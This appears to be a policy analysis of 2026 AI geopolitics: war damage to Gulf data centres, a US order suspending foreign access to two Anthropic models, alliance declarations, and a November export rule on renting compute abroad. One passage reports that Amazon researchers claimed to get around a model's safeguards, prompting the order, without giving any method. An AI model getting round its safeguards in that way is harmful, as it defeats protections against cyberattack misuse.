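The March attacks harmed many parties, including people who could not use their banking apps and had no say in where the servers were located. Amazon had to repair its buildings and gave affected customers relief on their bills, but that relief does not restore lost data or make up for lost trade. Many ordinary commercial insurance policies exclude armed conflict. The UAE has to defend the sites, and it let some organisations move data abroad despite its usually strict rules on keeping data in the country.

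None of the terms in Chavez's comparison assigns these losses. The safeguards are meant to keep technology from China, and the London arbitration covers breaches of them. The contracts are mostly secret, so some may well divide the cost of war damage between owner and tenant. The July 2026 rule eased imports for the Emirati government, G42 and American companies after the UAE had fought alongside the United States, but this does not compensate the businesses and residents who lost services.

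Assigning the costs would also require judging why Iran attacked. It had fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE by September, and a country with American bases would have been a target even without data centres. Hosting data centres added targets and exposed the banks and companies that relied on them. An Emirati negotiator could argue that Washington should help protect sites that Iran attacks because they are American. Washington could answer that the UAE asked for them and chose to join the war. OpenAI's lease was still unsigned in September, so the company and G42 could use it to settle at least who pays for the air defences and who bears the loss if they fail.

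## The June 2026 suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent a letter ordering Anthropic, an American developer, to stop giving foreigners access to its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both down for everyone that night. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The letter interrupted service without damaging data centres, unlike the Iranian drones that had disrupted cloud services in the Gulf three months earlier.

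### The order and the shutdown

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards, especially against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and covered any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all users, including Americans. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

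Officials confirmed much less. One told Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Bloomberg and Reuters then obtained copies. Bloomberg reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and gave no basis for the restrictions (The Straits Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*). Reuters reported that Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models (iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). The two accounts are compatible if Lutnick named the kind of risk that the law requires but offered no facts to support it.

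An unnamed official told Axios that the department acted after another company claimed to have got around the model's safeguards, according to the Greek news site Newsbomb's *Η κυβέρνηση Τραμπ απαγορεύει την πρόσβαση αλλοδαπών στην τεχνητή νοημοσύνη της Anthropic*. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*, identified that company as Amazon, and Anthropic later confirmed that Amazon's researchers had written the report.

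Anthropic said that the report exposed only minor weaknesses that other public models could also find, and that the government had so far given it only verbal evidence. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. The Commerce Department declined to comment to Bloomberg, so most of the public information about the alleged weakness comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in playing it down.

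The two sides also gave different accounts of what happened before the order. The official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to suspend the release. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved it. Both accounts could be true if officials changed their minds after seeing Amazon's report.

### How the restrictions ended

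On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter. It removed the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to named entities, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described these entities as American organisations that defend and operate critical infrastructure. Fortune (2026) notes that the letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

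The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown. Press reports give both dates for the end of the suspension. Access to Mythos 5 remained limited, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government on access for Glasswing's other partners, including the foreign ones.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government, according to DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters. By its own account, Anthropic also promised officials early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, computing capacity for government testing, and its reports on malicious use before publication. It also added a safeguard that blocks harmless requests more often, which affects customers worldwide. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* adds that the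 department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement. The AZB is a minor outlet and no stronger source confirms this detail, but the legal powers behind the first letter would allow a second one anyway.

The negotiations therefore took place between a government and a company under its jurisdiction. Anthropic, most recently valued at more than $900 billion, had confidentially filed to go public and could not move its business beyond the reach of US law. It had already spent the money to develop the models, so the government could demand new terms for letting it sell them. This resembles hold-up, although the government's interest was security and it may have thought the danger was real.

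### Nationality and location

Under the order's wording, hosting the models on servers outside the United States would not have removed the need for a licence. Lutnick required one for any export, re-export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and meeting either condition was enough.

| User | Server | Licence required under the wording? |
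|---|---|---|
| German in Berlin | United States | Yes, on both grounds |
| German in San Francisco | United States | Yes, because of nationality |
| German in Berlin | Germany | Yes, because of nationality |
| American in Berlin | United States | Probably, because the destination is abroad |
| American in San Francisco | United States | No, but Anthropic shut off access anyway |

The second row depends on the "deemed export" rule. If someone in the United States gives controlled technology to a foreigner there, American law treats the transfer as an export to that person's country. The regulations do not count permanent residents as foreign persons.

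*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by lawyers at Mayer Brown on Mondaq, identifies two new legal claims in the order. The department treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, where earlier rules had covered only its weights or source code. It also treated access over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that using software on a remote server was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked it.

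*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains why the older law fits poorly. Export controls assume that something crosses a border. When a customer in Paris sends a request to a model in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia and only the request and answer travel. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority. Unless a court rules on the question, the government can claim that authority again.

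Servers in Europe would almost certainly not have kept Fable 5 available. Anthropic sells the model through its own platform and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All four companies are American, so the US government could have punished them for serving a German customer from a data centre in Frankfurt. A European court could perhaps have ordered the local subsidiary to continue service, but it would have depended on a parent company that faced criminal penalties for helping.

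A European operator with its own copy of the weights could have kept the model running, although the United States would still have claimed jurisdiction, because its order covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The operator would have risked fines and the loss of future American chips and models. The EU's 1996 "blocking statute" forbids European companies to obey the foreign laws it lists, which are mainly US sanctions on Cuba and Iran. Despite the statute, large European companies left Iran after the United States reimposed sanctions in 2018, because they had more to lose in America.

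Anthropic does not give customers its weights, so no European company was in this position. Open-weight models raise a different problem for Washington. As Reddie points out, nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights, and export restrictions had so far not covered these models.

### Weaponised interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman developed a theory of such cut-offs in "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019). They argued that traffic in a network concentrates in a few hubs because newcomers gain most by joining the ones others already use, as when a bank chooses a payment system. A state with legal power over a hub can deny others access, which Farrell and Newman called the chokepoint effect, or collect information passing through the hub, which they called the panopticon effect. The state also needs laws and agencies that let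 it exploit the hub.

Their best-known case is SWIFT, a Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. The panopticon effect occurred after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the US Treasury was able to obtain SWIFT's records by subpoena because the company kept a copy in Virginia. The chokepoint effect came in 2012, when SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks after American pressure and a new European law.

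SWIFT also shows when moving servers can help. It opened a data centre in Switzerland in 2009 and stopped storing messages between European banks in the United States. The subpoenas no longer reached those records, and Washington had to negotiate an agreement with the EU in 2010 to regain access. The move worked because a European company controlled the servers, whereas Anthropic would remain an American company wherever it put its own.

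The chokepoint part of the theory describes the June shutdown well. Foreign users depended on a model that one company controlled, and the US government had power over that company. The Commerce Department also had a legal instrument it could use within a day, even if its authority was doubtful. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the move the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

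The theory fits the government's purpose less well. Farrell and Newman focused mainly on states that use networks to coerce other states, and the United States made no known demand of any ally in June. Lutnick had an obvious opportunity to make one when he travelled with President Trump to the G7 summit in France days after signing the letter. The restrictions ended after Anthropic made promises, and no foreign government is known to have offered anything. At a public event during the suspension, Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, described the careful release of advanced models as a way to protect America's partners from attack, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

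A dispute with the company may also have motivated the suspension. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Some officials may have welcomed a reason to restrict the company. However, the White House also asked OpenAI, with which it had no such dispute, to limit the release of its next model. This makes concern about cyberattacks a more likely explanation than revenge alone.

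Evidence for the panopticon effect is limited. To detect misuse, Anthropic required customers to let it keep Fable 5 data for 30 days, and it promised to share more threat intelligence with US agencies. Washington may therefore learn more about how foreigners misuse the model. There is no public sign that Washington used the episode to read foreign governments' requests, although American law already allows it to demand data from US companies.

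The shutdown was also too broad to make a good threat. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans, so the order also cut off American customers and the company's income from them. A government that wanted to pressure one country would hesitate to issue such an order. Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to find out which of their users are foreign nationals and which internal systems call the restricted models. If developers and their customers build reliable nationality checks, the next order could leave Americans connected. Companies could then comply more easily, and a cut-off aimed at a single country would harm the United States much less.

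### What allies learned

The suspension probably did little direct harm to most users. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations are likely to have rebuilt their work around it, and older models were still available. Users of Mythos 5 had more to lose. Axios reported that the removal stunted allies' cyber capabilities and left them uncertain about future access.

That uncertainty matters more than the nineteen days because allies learned that Washington could withdraw a model in an evening and was prepared to do so without exempting them. Even the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule had spared eighteen close allies from its main restrictions on chips. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but British users lost access along with everyone else.

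An ally could also take some reassurance from the episode. The US government reversed the order quickly, and American companies and security experts lobbied against it. A foreign government can expect similar support inside the United States whenever a restriction hurts US firms, but could expect less if the restriction affected only its own citizens.

### Who gets the next model

On 2 June, ten days before the shutdown, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary system in which developers show the government their most advanced models before release. According to Newsbomb's account of the Axios report, the order explicitly avoided licensing. The Commerce Department then imposed a licence on Anthropic under other laws. By the end of the month, OpenAI had agreed to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI objected,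 saying it did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default".

A foreign ministry that wants an advanced model early may now need the approval of both the developer and the US government. Neither has published criteria the ministry could use to judge whether it qualifies. The arrangement also gives companies public responsibilities. Reddie argues that when a government regulates who may use a model, developers have to monitor customers and judge their intentions, and that the developers' commercial interests may not match the public's.

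European institutions that wanted Mythos had to seek it through Project Glasswing, because Anthropic did not sell it openly. This put them in a weak position, because hackers can use a powerful model to find flaws in European banks and power grids whether or not European defenders have it too. A refusal may therefore leave Europe worse off than before the model existed. The US government has some reason to share, because an attack on a European bank could spread to American ones. But it can also reduce that risk by giving the model to American security companies with European customers, which would leave the EU with no control over access.

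The EU could offer to change its laws in exchange for better access, and the Trump administration has shown interest in such a trade. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on exports of American chips against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered discriminatory. That threat is closer to weaponised interdependence than the June order is, because it made access conditional on a specific concession. The European Commission replied that regulating its own market was its sovereign right. It has a technology dialogue with Washington but refuses to negotiate over EU laws.

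There are bargaining reasons for this refusal as well as constitutional ones. The EU needs years to pass or amend a major law, whereas the Commerce Department showed that it can withdraw a model within hours. If Brussels weakened a law in exchange for access, Washington could withdraw that access long before Brussels could restore the law. A fairer exchange would involve commitments that both sides can withdraw at similar speed, such as sharing test results or procurement contracts.

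### What dependent states can threaten

The EU's largest asset is its market of about 450 million people. It could exclude American AI companies from public contracts, delay approvals or impose large fines. These measures would hurt developers that need European revenue, and they might then lobby Washington. But exclusion would deprive Europeans of the models they want. Exclusion is also a weaker threat while computing capacity is scarce, since a developer that loses a European customer can sell the capacity to someone else.

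The Anti-Coercion Instrument, an EU law in force since 2023, allows the EU to restrict trade, investment and public procurement if a foreign government uses economic pressure to change a policy of the EU or a member state. Trump's 2025 threat might have met that definition. The June order almost certainly would not have, because Washington did not ask Europe to change anything. Europe therefore has no prepared response when a partner cuts off supply for its own reasons.

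The Netherlands has a stronger threat because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses to print the most advanced chips. If the Dutch government stopped exports and servicing, TSMC could not add new machines and its existing ones would gradually fail. Nvidia depends on TSMC, so the American AI industry would eventually suffer.

The threat would be hard to carry out. Doing so would hurt Taiwan and South Korea first, then reduce the supply of chips to everyone, including Europe. ASML also makes its light sources in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate against the same machines. National governments in the EU issue export licences, so Brussels could not make the decision itself. Such a step might deter a long, deliberate cut-off of Europe, but it would be far out of proportion to a nineteen-day suspension.

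Local data centres offer less protection than their location suggests, as the case of the German server showed. A host could still demand better contracts in exchange for permission to build, such as several months' notice before the operator withdraws a model, or a guarantee that an older version will stay available. A government could also ask the developer to deposit a copy of the weights with a trustee in Europe. Washington would have to allow this in advance, since sending weights abroad is an export in the ordinary sense, and the developer would worry about theft. If both agreed, the deposit would make a later cut-off less effective, because the customer would already have the model.

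In September 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France proposed pooling capacity, which would let several countries share the cost of a large cluster and negotiate as one customer. By Epoch AI's estimates, about 18% of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China. American companies operated 56%, by value, of the AI projects in Richardson and colleagues' sample. If they operate the same share of this compute, about 8% of the world's total is left for everyone else. Even a pool of all that remains would be small, and nearly all its chips would be American designs.

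Members of a pool would also have to agree who gets capacity in a crisis. Suppose ten countries share a cluster that normally runs at half capacity. If only one loses its foreign supply, the pool can help it. If all ten lose access on the same evening, as happened in June, they all want extra capacity at once. The pool is therefore good insurance against separate failures, but much weaker against a worldwide order.

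### What Pax Silica commits its members to

Some governments are trying to secure their supply by moving closer to the United States. Pax Silica, an American-led group launched in December 2025, aims to protect AI supply chains, from minerals to finished models. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists 25 signatories by August 2026, and 35 countries that had signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. When India joined in February, Helberg said the signatories were rejecting "weaponised dependency", according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*.

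The founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, has one sentence on access, which says that members "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. It also lists frontier models among the areas in which members encourage partnership. It does not define a trusted partner, set quantities or a minimum period of supply, or create a procedure for complaints. In March, an analyst for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) saw the promise as a reversal of the AI Diffusion Rule and noted that it had no licensing requirements attached "yet". Three months later, the Commerce Department required a licence for every foreign user of Fable 5.

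The June suspension directly tested that promise. On 25 June The National listed Japan, the UK, Germany and the EU among Pax Silica's members, and none of their residents could use Fable 5 that day. Asked about the restrictions, a State Department representative told the newspaper that American technological dominance was compatible with protecting critical technologies, and that Pax Silica was based on that understanding. On this reading, the US government did not break its promise, which never limited its right to withhold technology it considered dangerous.

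Ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the UK. *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026) reports that Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week. The signatories use "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

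Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the text. The signatories declare that protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure is "a shared endeavor" and resolve to set up working groups. The State Department proposed five, on subjects such as supply chains, security and the adoption of AI. The preamble recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but the signatories do not promise any such access.

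The new definitions may even help a government that wants to restrict access. Sensitive technology includes software whose misuse "could pose significant risks" to members' national security. A powerful model with an alleged flaw in its safeguards would easily qualify. Critical infrastructure includes digital systems whose disruption would cause serious harm, and a partner could argue that this covers a model its hospitals rely on. But the text addresses hostile actors and provides no remedy against a member that disrupts another's supply.

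Neither declaration therefore guarantees access to anything. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the original as a non-binding declaration of intent that introduced no new semiconductor policy. The treatment of chips in the Middle East supports this view. Israel, Qatar and the UAE all belong to Pax Silica, yet only the UAE received the easier export status in July. Its advantage came from a US regulation, which protects it better than a declaration does because exporters can rely on the regulation without asking permission. The Commerce Department can still rewrite that regulation, however.

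### Integration or self-reliance

In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean argues for integration because no country, including the United States, can supply all its own minerals, chips, networks, energy and expertise. He says a flexible group lets each member contribute what it does best. He also thinks Washington has an incentive to deliver benefits, because partners that see none may turn to Chinese suppliers. Bean acknowledges criticism that the group is non-binding and centred on the United States, and concedes that it had few tangible results by the summer.

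If Bean is right, integration strengthens a dependent state's position by making it more damaging to exclude. A country that refines minerals or packages chips for American companies can hurt them by leaving, and the companies' lobbyists have reason to defend the country. A government that waits for a domestic alternative also loses the immediate value of access to the best models. But closer alignment may require a member to enforce American restrictions on China and give up Chinese suppliers, as G42 did in the UAE, and this worsens the member's outside option. Joining may also displease China. When asked about the San Francisco Declaration, China's foreign ministry said it opposed closed, exclusive groupings, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

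States pursue self-reliance to improve their outside option directly. Europe has some of what it needs, including ASML and the French developer Mistral, in which ASML invested €1.3 billion in 2025. But based on the Wall Street Journal's figure for AI capacity, a 200-megawatt site would cost $10 billion or more. A German site would take years to build and still need foreign chips. It would also need a model to run, and the best open-weight models are behind frontier models.

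Most states therefore cannot be fully self-reliant, but a smaller standby system may be worth its cost. Suppose a ministry gains 100 units of value a year from a frontier model hosted abroad, and nothing if it loses access. For 6 units a year, it could keep an open-weight model ready on local chips, which would provide 60% of that value during a cut-off.

| Length of cut-off | Loss without standby | Loss with standby | Loss avoided |
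|---|---|---|---|
| 19 days | 5.2 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 6 months | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 1 year | 100 | 40 | 60 |

The standby is worth funding if it avoids an expected loss of more than 6 units a year. To reach that threshold, suspensions like the one in June would have to happen about twice a year. A year-long cut-off would need only a 10% annual chance, because 10% of 60 is 6. The June episode alone is a poor reason to spend heavily, unless a government concludes from it that a much longer cut-off has become likely.

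The example leaves out the disruption of switching systems, which strengthens the case for preparing a substitute early. It also assumes that every foreign model disappears at once. In June a ministry could have moved to Claude Opus 4.8 or a rival's model the same evening, so a contract with a second American supplier would have been cheaper insurance. That contract would not help against an order covering all American developers. A government could use a second supplier for ordinary work and keep local capacity for the few services that cannot stop.

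## The November 2026 rule on renting compute in Southeast Asia and Brazil

On 19 November 2026, a US rule took effect that restricts the supply of advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American. Data centres in Southeast Asia had been buying American-designed chips and renting them to Chinese companies that could not buy the chips themselves.

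The host countries control the land, electricity and building permits, but they depend on the US government for approval to obtain chips and on Chinese customers for part of their income. The November rule threatened a service these countries sold to others, whereas the US government's suspension of Anthropic's models in June cost allies a service they used.

### How Chinese companies came to rent abroad

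The United States began restricting sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the restriction to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, wherever they took delivery. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, could not buy the chips through a subsidiary in Singapore, but a Singaporean or Malaysian company could buy them, install them in Malaysia and rent them to ByteDance. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the older controls restricted shipments, while Chinese companies kept renting capacity in third countries.

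Engineers from one Chinese company reportedly carried 80 terabytes of training data to Malaysian data centres and developed models there to take back to China, according to Mondaq's *Post-Recission* (2025).

Chinese demand was only part of the reason Southeast Asia attracted so much investment in these years. In 2024 Oracle announced plans to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, Microsoft $2.2 billion and Google $2 billion. ByteDance planned to spend about $2.1 billion there. Such totals overstate the gain to the host, because companies don't always spend what they announce and much of the money buys imported equipment. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite estimates that IT equipment makes up 80% of the cost, which would leave about $200 million of a $1 billion data centre for buildings, power systems and local labour. The host also earns taxes and rent, but Johor, the Malaysian state where many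 of the sites are, has to find water and electricity for them.

The Singaporean company Megaspeed drew particular attention in Washington. It operates data centres in Malaysia and spent more than $4.8 billion on Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China. Critics accused the Commerce Department of failing to act on the case. By 12 November, Chinese AI companies were trying to secure computing capacity abroad before a rule arrived.

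### Licences for data centres with Chinese customers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued the rule. Accounts of the timing differ because they describe different steps. BIS (2026) dated its announcement 15 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS filed the text for public inspection on 16 November, and the rule took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it. The rule sets a 90-day deadline for data centres that already had Chinese customers. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* mistakenly reported that the rule itself would take effect 90 days after publication.

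The first part of the rule applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives more than a set amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia and Iran. Subsidiaries count, because BIS looks at where the ultimate parent has its headquarters.

A supplier cannot avoid the licence requirement by staying ignorant. It has to obtain evidence of how the data centre checks its customers, including whether they are ultimately Chinese-owned. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use. The control also covers work done on another party's behalf. In an example from Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the supplier needs a licence when a customer from an unrestricted country trains a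 model for a Chinese company.

The obligation continues after delivery. If a data centre starts renting its chips to a Chinese company two years later, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer within the country, although the chips have not moved. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the owner or operator must then get authorisation.

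Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. An operator that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions". Its installed chips would still work, so the restrictions would mainly affect its next purchase. An operator with new chips could keep its Chinese customer for a few years before the lack of replacements hurt it, but one about to expand would feel the threat immediately.

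The rule exempts systems that only rank or suggest products and content. ByteDance could perhaps keep using rented chips to choose which videos people see, if the system did nothing else and the supplier reported the arrangement. The exemption doesn't cover generative models, so ByteDance could not use it for a chatbot.

### The threshold in chips

BIS sets the limit at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each value it processes. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is:

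1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Nvidia also advertises double that speed for data in which many values are zero, but the regulation doesn't count this shortcut. The threshold therefore equals about 758 H100s:

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a figure of about 750, which is consistent with this. The limit is roughly 333 chips for Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000.

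This is a small amount of compute for a large technology company. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 95 of them would need roughly 1 megawatt, not counting cooling. The Commerce Department had let the Emirati company G42 buy up to 35,000 much more powerful chips.

The limit applies to all restricted customers together, whether at one data centre or across "linked data centers", which share computing work as a single system. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s at each of ten unlinked sites if no other restricted company used those sites. Each site could run its own copies of a finished model and answer users' requests. Training one frontier model across the ten would be much harder, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly, and linking the sites for that purpose would bring them under the combined limit.

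### Licences for five countries

The second part of the rule requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, even if no Chinese company will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion there to be higher than normal. An earlier press report also listed Norway and South Africa, but the final rule left them out. The Commerce Secretary can add countries.

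The licence requirement for the five countries does not apply if the recipient or end user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. The supplier must instead send BIS a monthly report listing the parties, products, quantities and destination. American operators have no such exemption from the worldwide control on serving Chinese companies (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

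| Operator and location | Customers | Licence because of the country? | Licence because of the customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Malaysian | Yes | No |
| American company in Malaysia | Malaysian | No, if the supplier reports | No |
| American company in Malaysia | Chinese, using 2,000 H100s | No, if the supplier reports | Yes |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Chinese, using 2,000 H100s | Yes | Yes |
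| Japanese company in Japan | Chinese, using 2,000 H100s | No | Yes |
| Japanese company in Japan | Chinese, using 500 H100s | No | Probably not |

The last answer is uncertain because BIS has also reinterpreted an older rule. Under its interpretation, a supplier already needed a licence if a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's compute. A supplier could therefore need a licence even for a site below the new threshold.

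The exemption favours American companies over their local competitors. Ramkishen Rajan, a professor at the National University of Singapore, said in The Business Times article *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge* that two companies in the same building could face quite different rules. Singtel, the Singaporean telecoms company, rents out AI chips from a 6-megawatt system that serves only Singapore, mainly public bodies and researchers. Singtel needs licences for future chips even though it re-exports none. It expected little immediate effect because it had already installed 4 of the 6 megawatts.

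Local companies may adapt by becoming landlords to American cloud companies. The exemption covers American end users as well as American recipients, so a Malaysian company that owns a building could probably still fill it with chips for an American tenant, which would then control who used them. Malaysia would keep the construction work and much of the tax revenue, but a Malaysian company that wanted to run its own cloud would be at a disadvantage.

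Lenders could also make expansion harder. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns them that licensing problems could delay projects, cut revenue and reduce the value of collateral. An operator that borrowed against a long contract with a Chinese customer may lose the income it planned to use for repayment. The contract's terms on late or refused licences determine how much of that loss it can pass on.

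### What replaced the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration had never enforced. The older rule divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could receive chips without quantity limits. Suppliers to China and other arms-embargoed countries needed licences that BIS would normally refuse. All other countries, including the five now singled out, were in the middle tier.

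Each country in the middle tier had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). A country could double its allocation by making security commitments to Washington. An exception for smaller buyers allowed each recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

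| | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal and Mexico | Limited by a country allocation | No new licence based on location |
| Malaysia and the other four | Limited by a country allocation | Licence for non-American recipients, with no fixed quantity |
| Small orders to those five | Exempt up to about 1,700 H100s a year | No general exemption |
| Weights of advanced closed models | Controlled | Control removed |

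Most middle-tier countries are better off under the new rule. A Malaysian company may be worse off, because BIS would have presumed approval for licences within the old allocation and now decides each application individually. An American company in Malaysia can import more freely than under the old rule, as long as it reports its purchases and limits its Chinese customers.

When the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would drop the old rule, it argued that the tiers would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". In November 2026, it gave five of those countries a separate status. The new list is shorter and BIS ties it to a specific risk, but Singtel faces a burden that a nearby American competitor does not.

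### Can BIS regulate rented compute?

Like the June order on Anthropic's models, the rule departs from the department's earlier advice on remote computing. According to WilmerHale, BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access. Congress has not passed the bill, and an opponent of the rule could argue that BIS would not have sought the power if it already had it.

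The government's best answer is that the rule regulates chips, which US law still covers after they leave the country. Other export controls already depend on what a buyer will do with the goods. BIS therefore has a fairly strong legal case for refusing to license new chips for a data centre with Chinese customers.

BIS's claim over existing data centres is weaker. An operator that continues an old contract has not shipped anything or changed how its equipment is used. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which legal prohibition such an operator would break without a licence. But if BIS can lawfully restrict the operator's future supplies, the operator has a strong reason to apply for a licence anyway. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary court review, so a challenger would probably have to show that BIS had exceeded its powers under the statute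 or the Constitution.

BIS also claims that some past arrangements were illegal, because the older restriction on chips "for" a Chinese company always covered chips that the company paid for indirectly, or chips in a data centre where it used most of the compute. BIS advises companies that broke this restriction to report themselves. The Straits Times reported that serving Chinese companies had not been illegal until the new rule, and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims contestable. The claims still create a risk for operators, because applying for a licence to keep a Chinese customer may reveal an arrangement that BIS regards as a past violation.

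### Why Singapore and Malaysia responded differently

Singapore's ministries announced within hours that they were studying the rule, talking to affected companies and exploring with US officials "trusted access" for Singaporean businesses. A government spokesperson said that the country did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to break other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

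Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, said that the government would investigate companies that violated Singapore's own laws, which is not a promise to enforce American export controls. Its Megaspeed investigation concerns suspected false declarations about servers, which Singapore can punish regardless of US policy. According to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*, Singapore opened the case in February 2025 and learned around June that BIS was also interested in the company. It then asked Washington for help because the American server maker Supermicro had provided very little information.

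Singapore has good reason to offer checks. Teo counted about 6,000 American companies there, and the country could lose business far beyond data centres if it gained a reputation for diversion. Its companies also need BIS licences. When BIS decides on licences, it will consider how effective a country's export controls are and how closely the country cooperates on enforcement. Singapore can present its investigations as evidence on both points and ask for American cooperation in return.

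Malaysia has placed more of the burden on operators. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to export, tranship or transit advanced American AI chips. Shortly before the November rule, its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. The permit can help stop chip smuggling out of Malaysia, and the disclosures would help officials judge whether chips are missing, but neither measure prevents a data centre from renting chips to a Chinese company.

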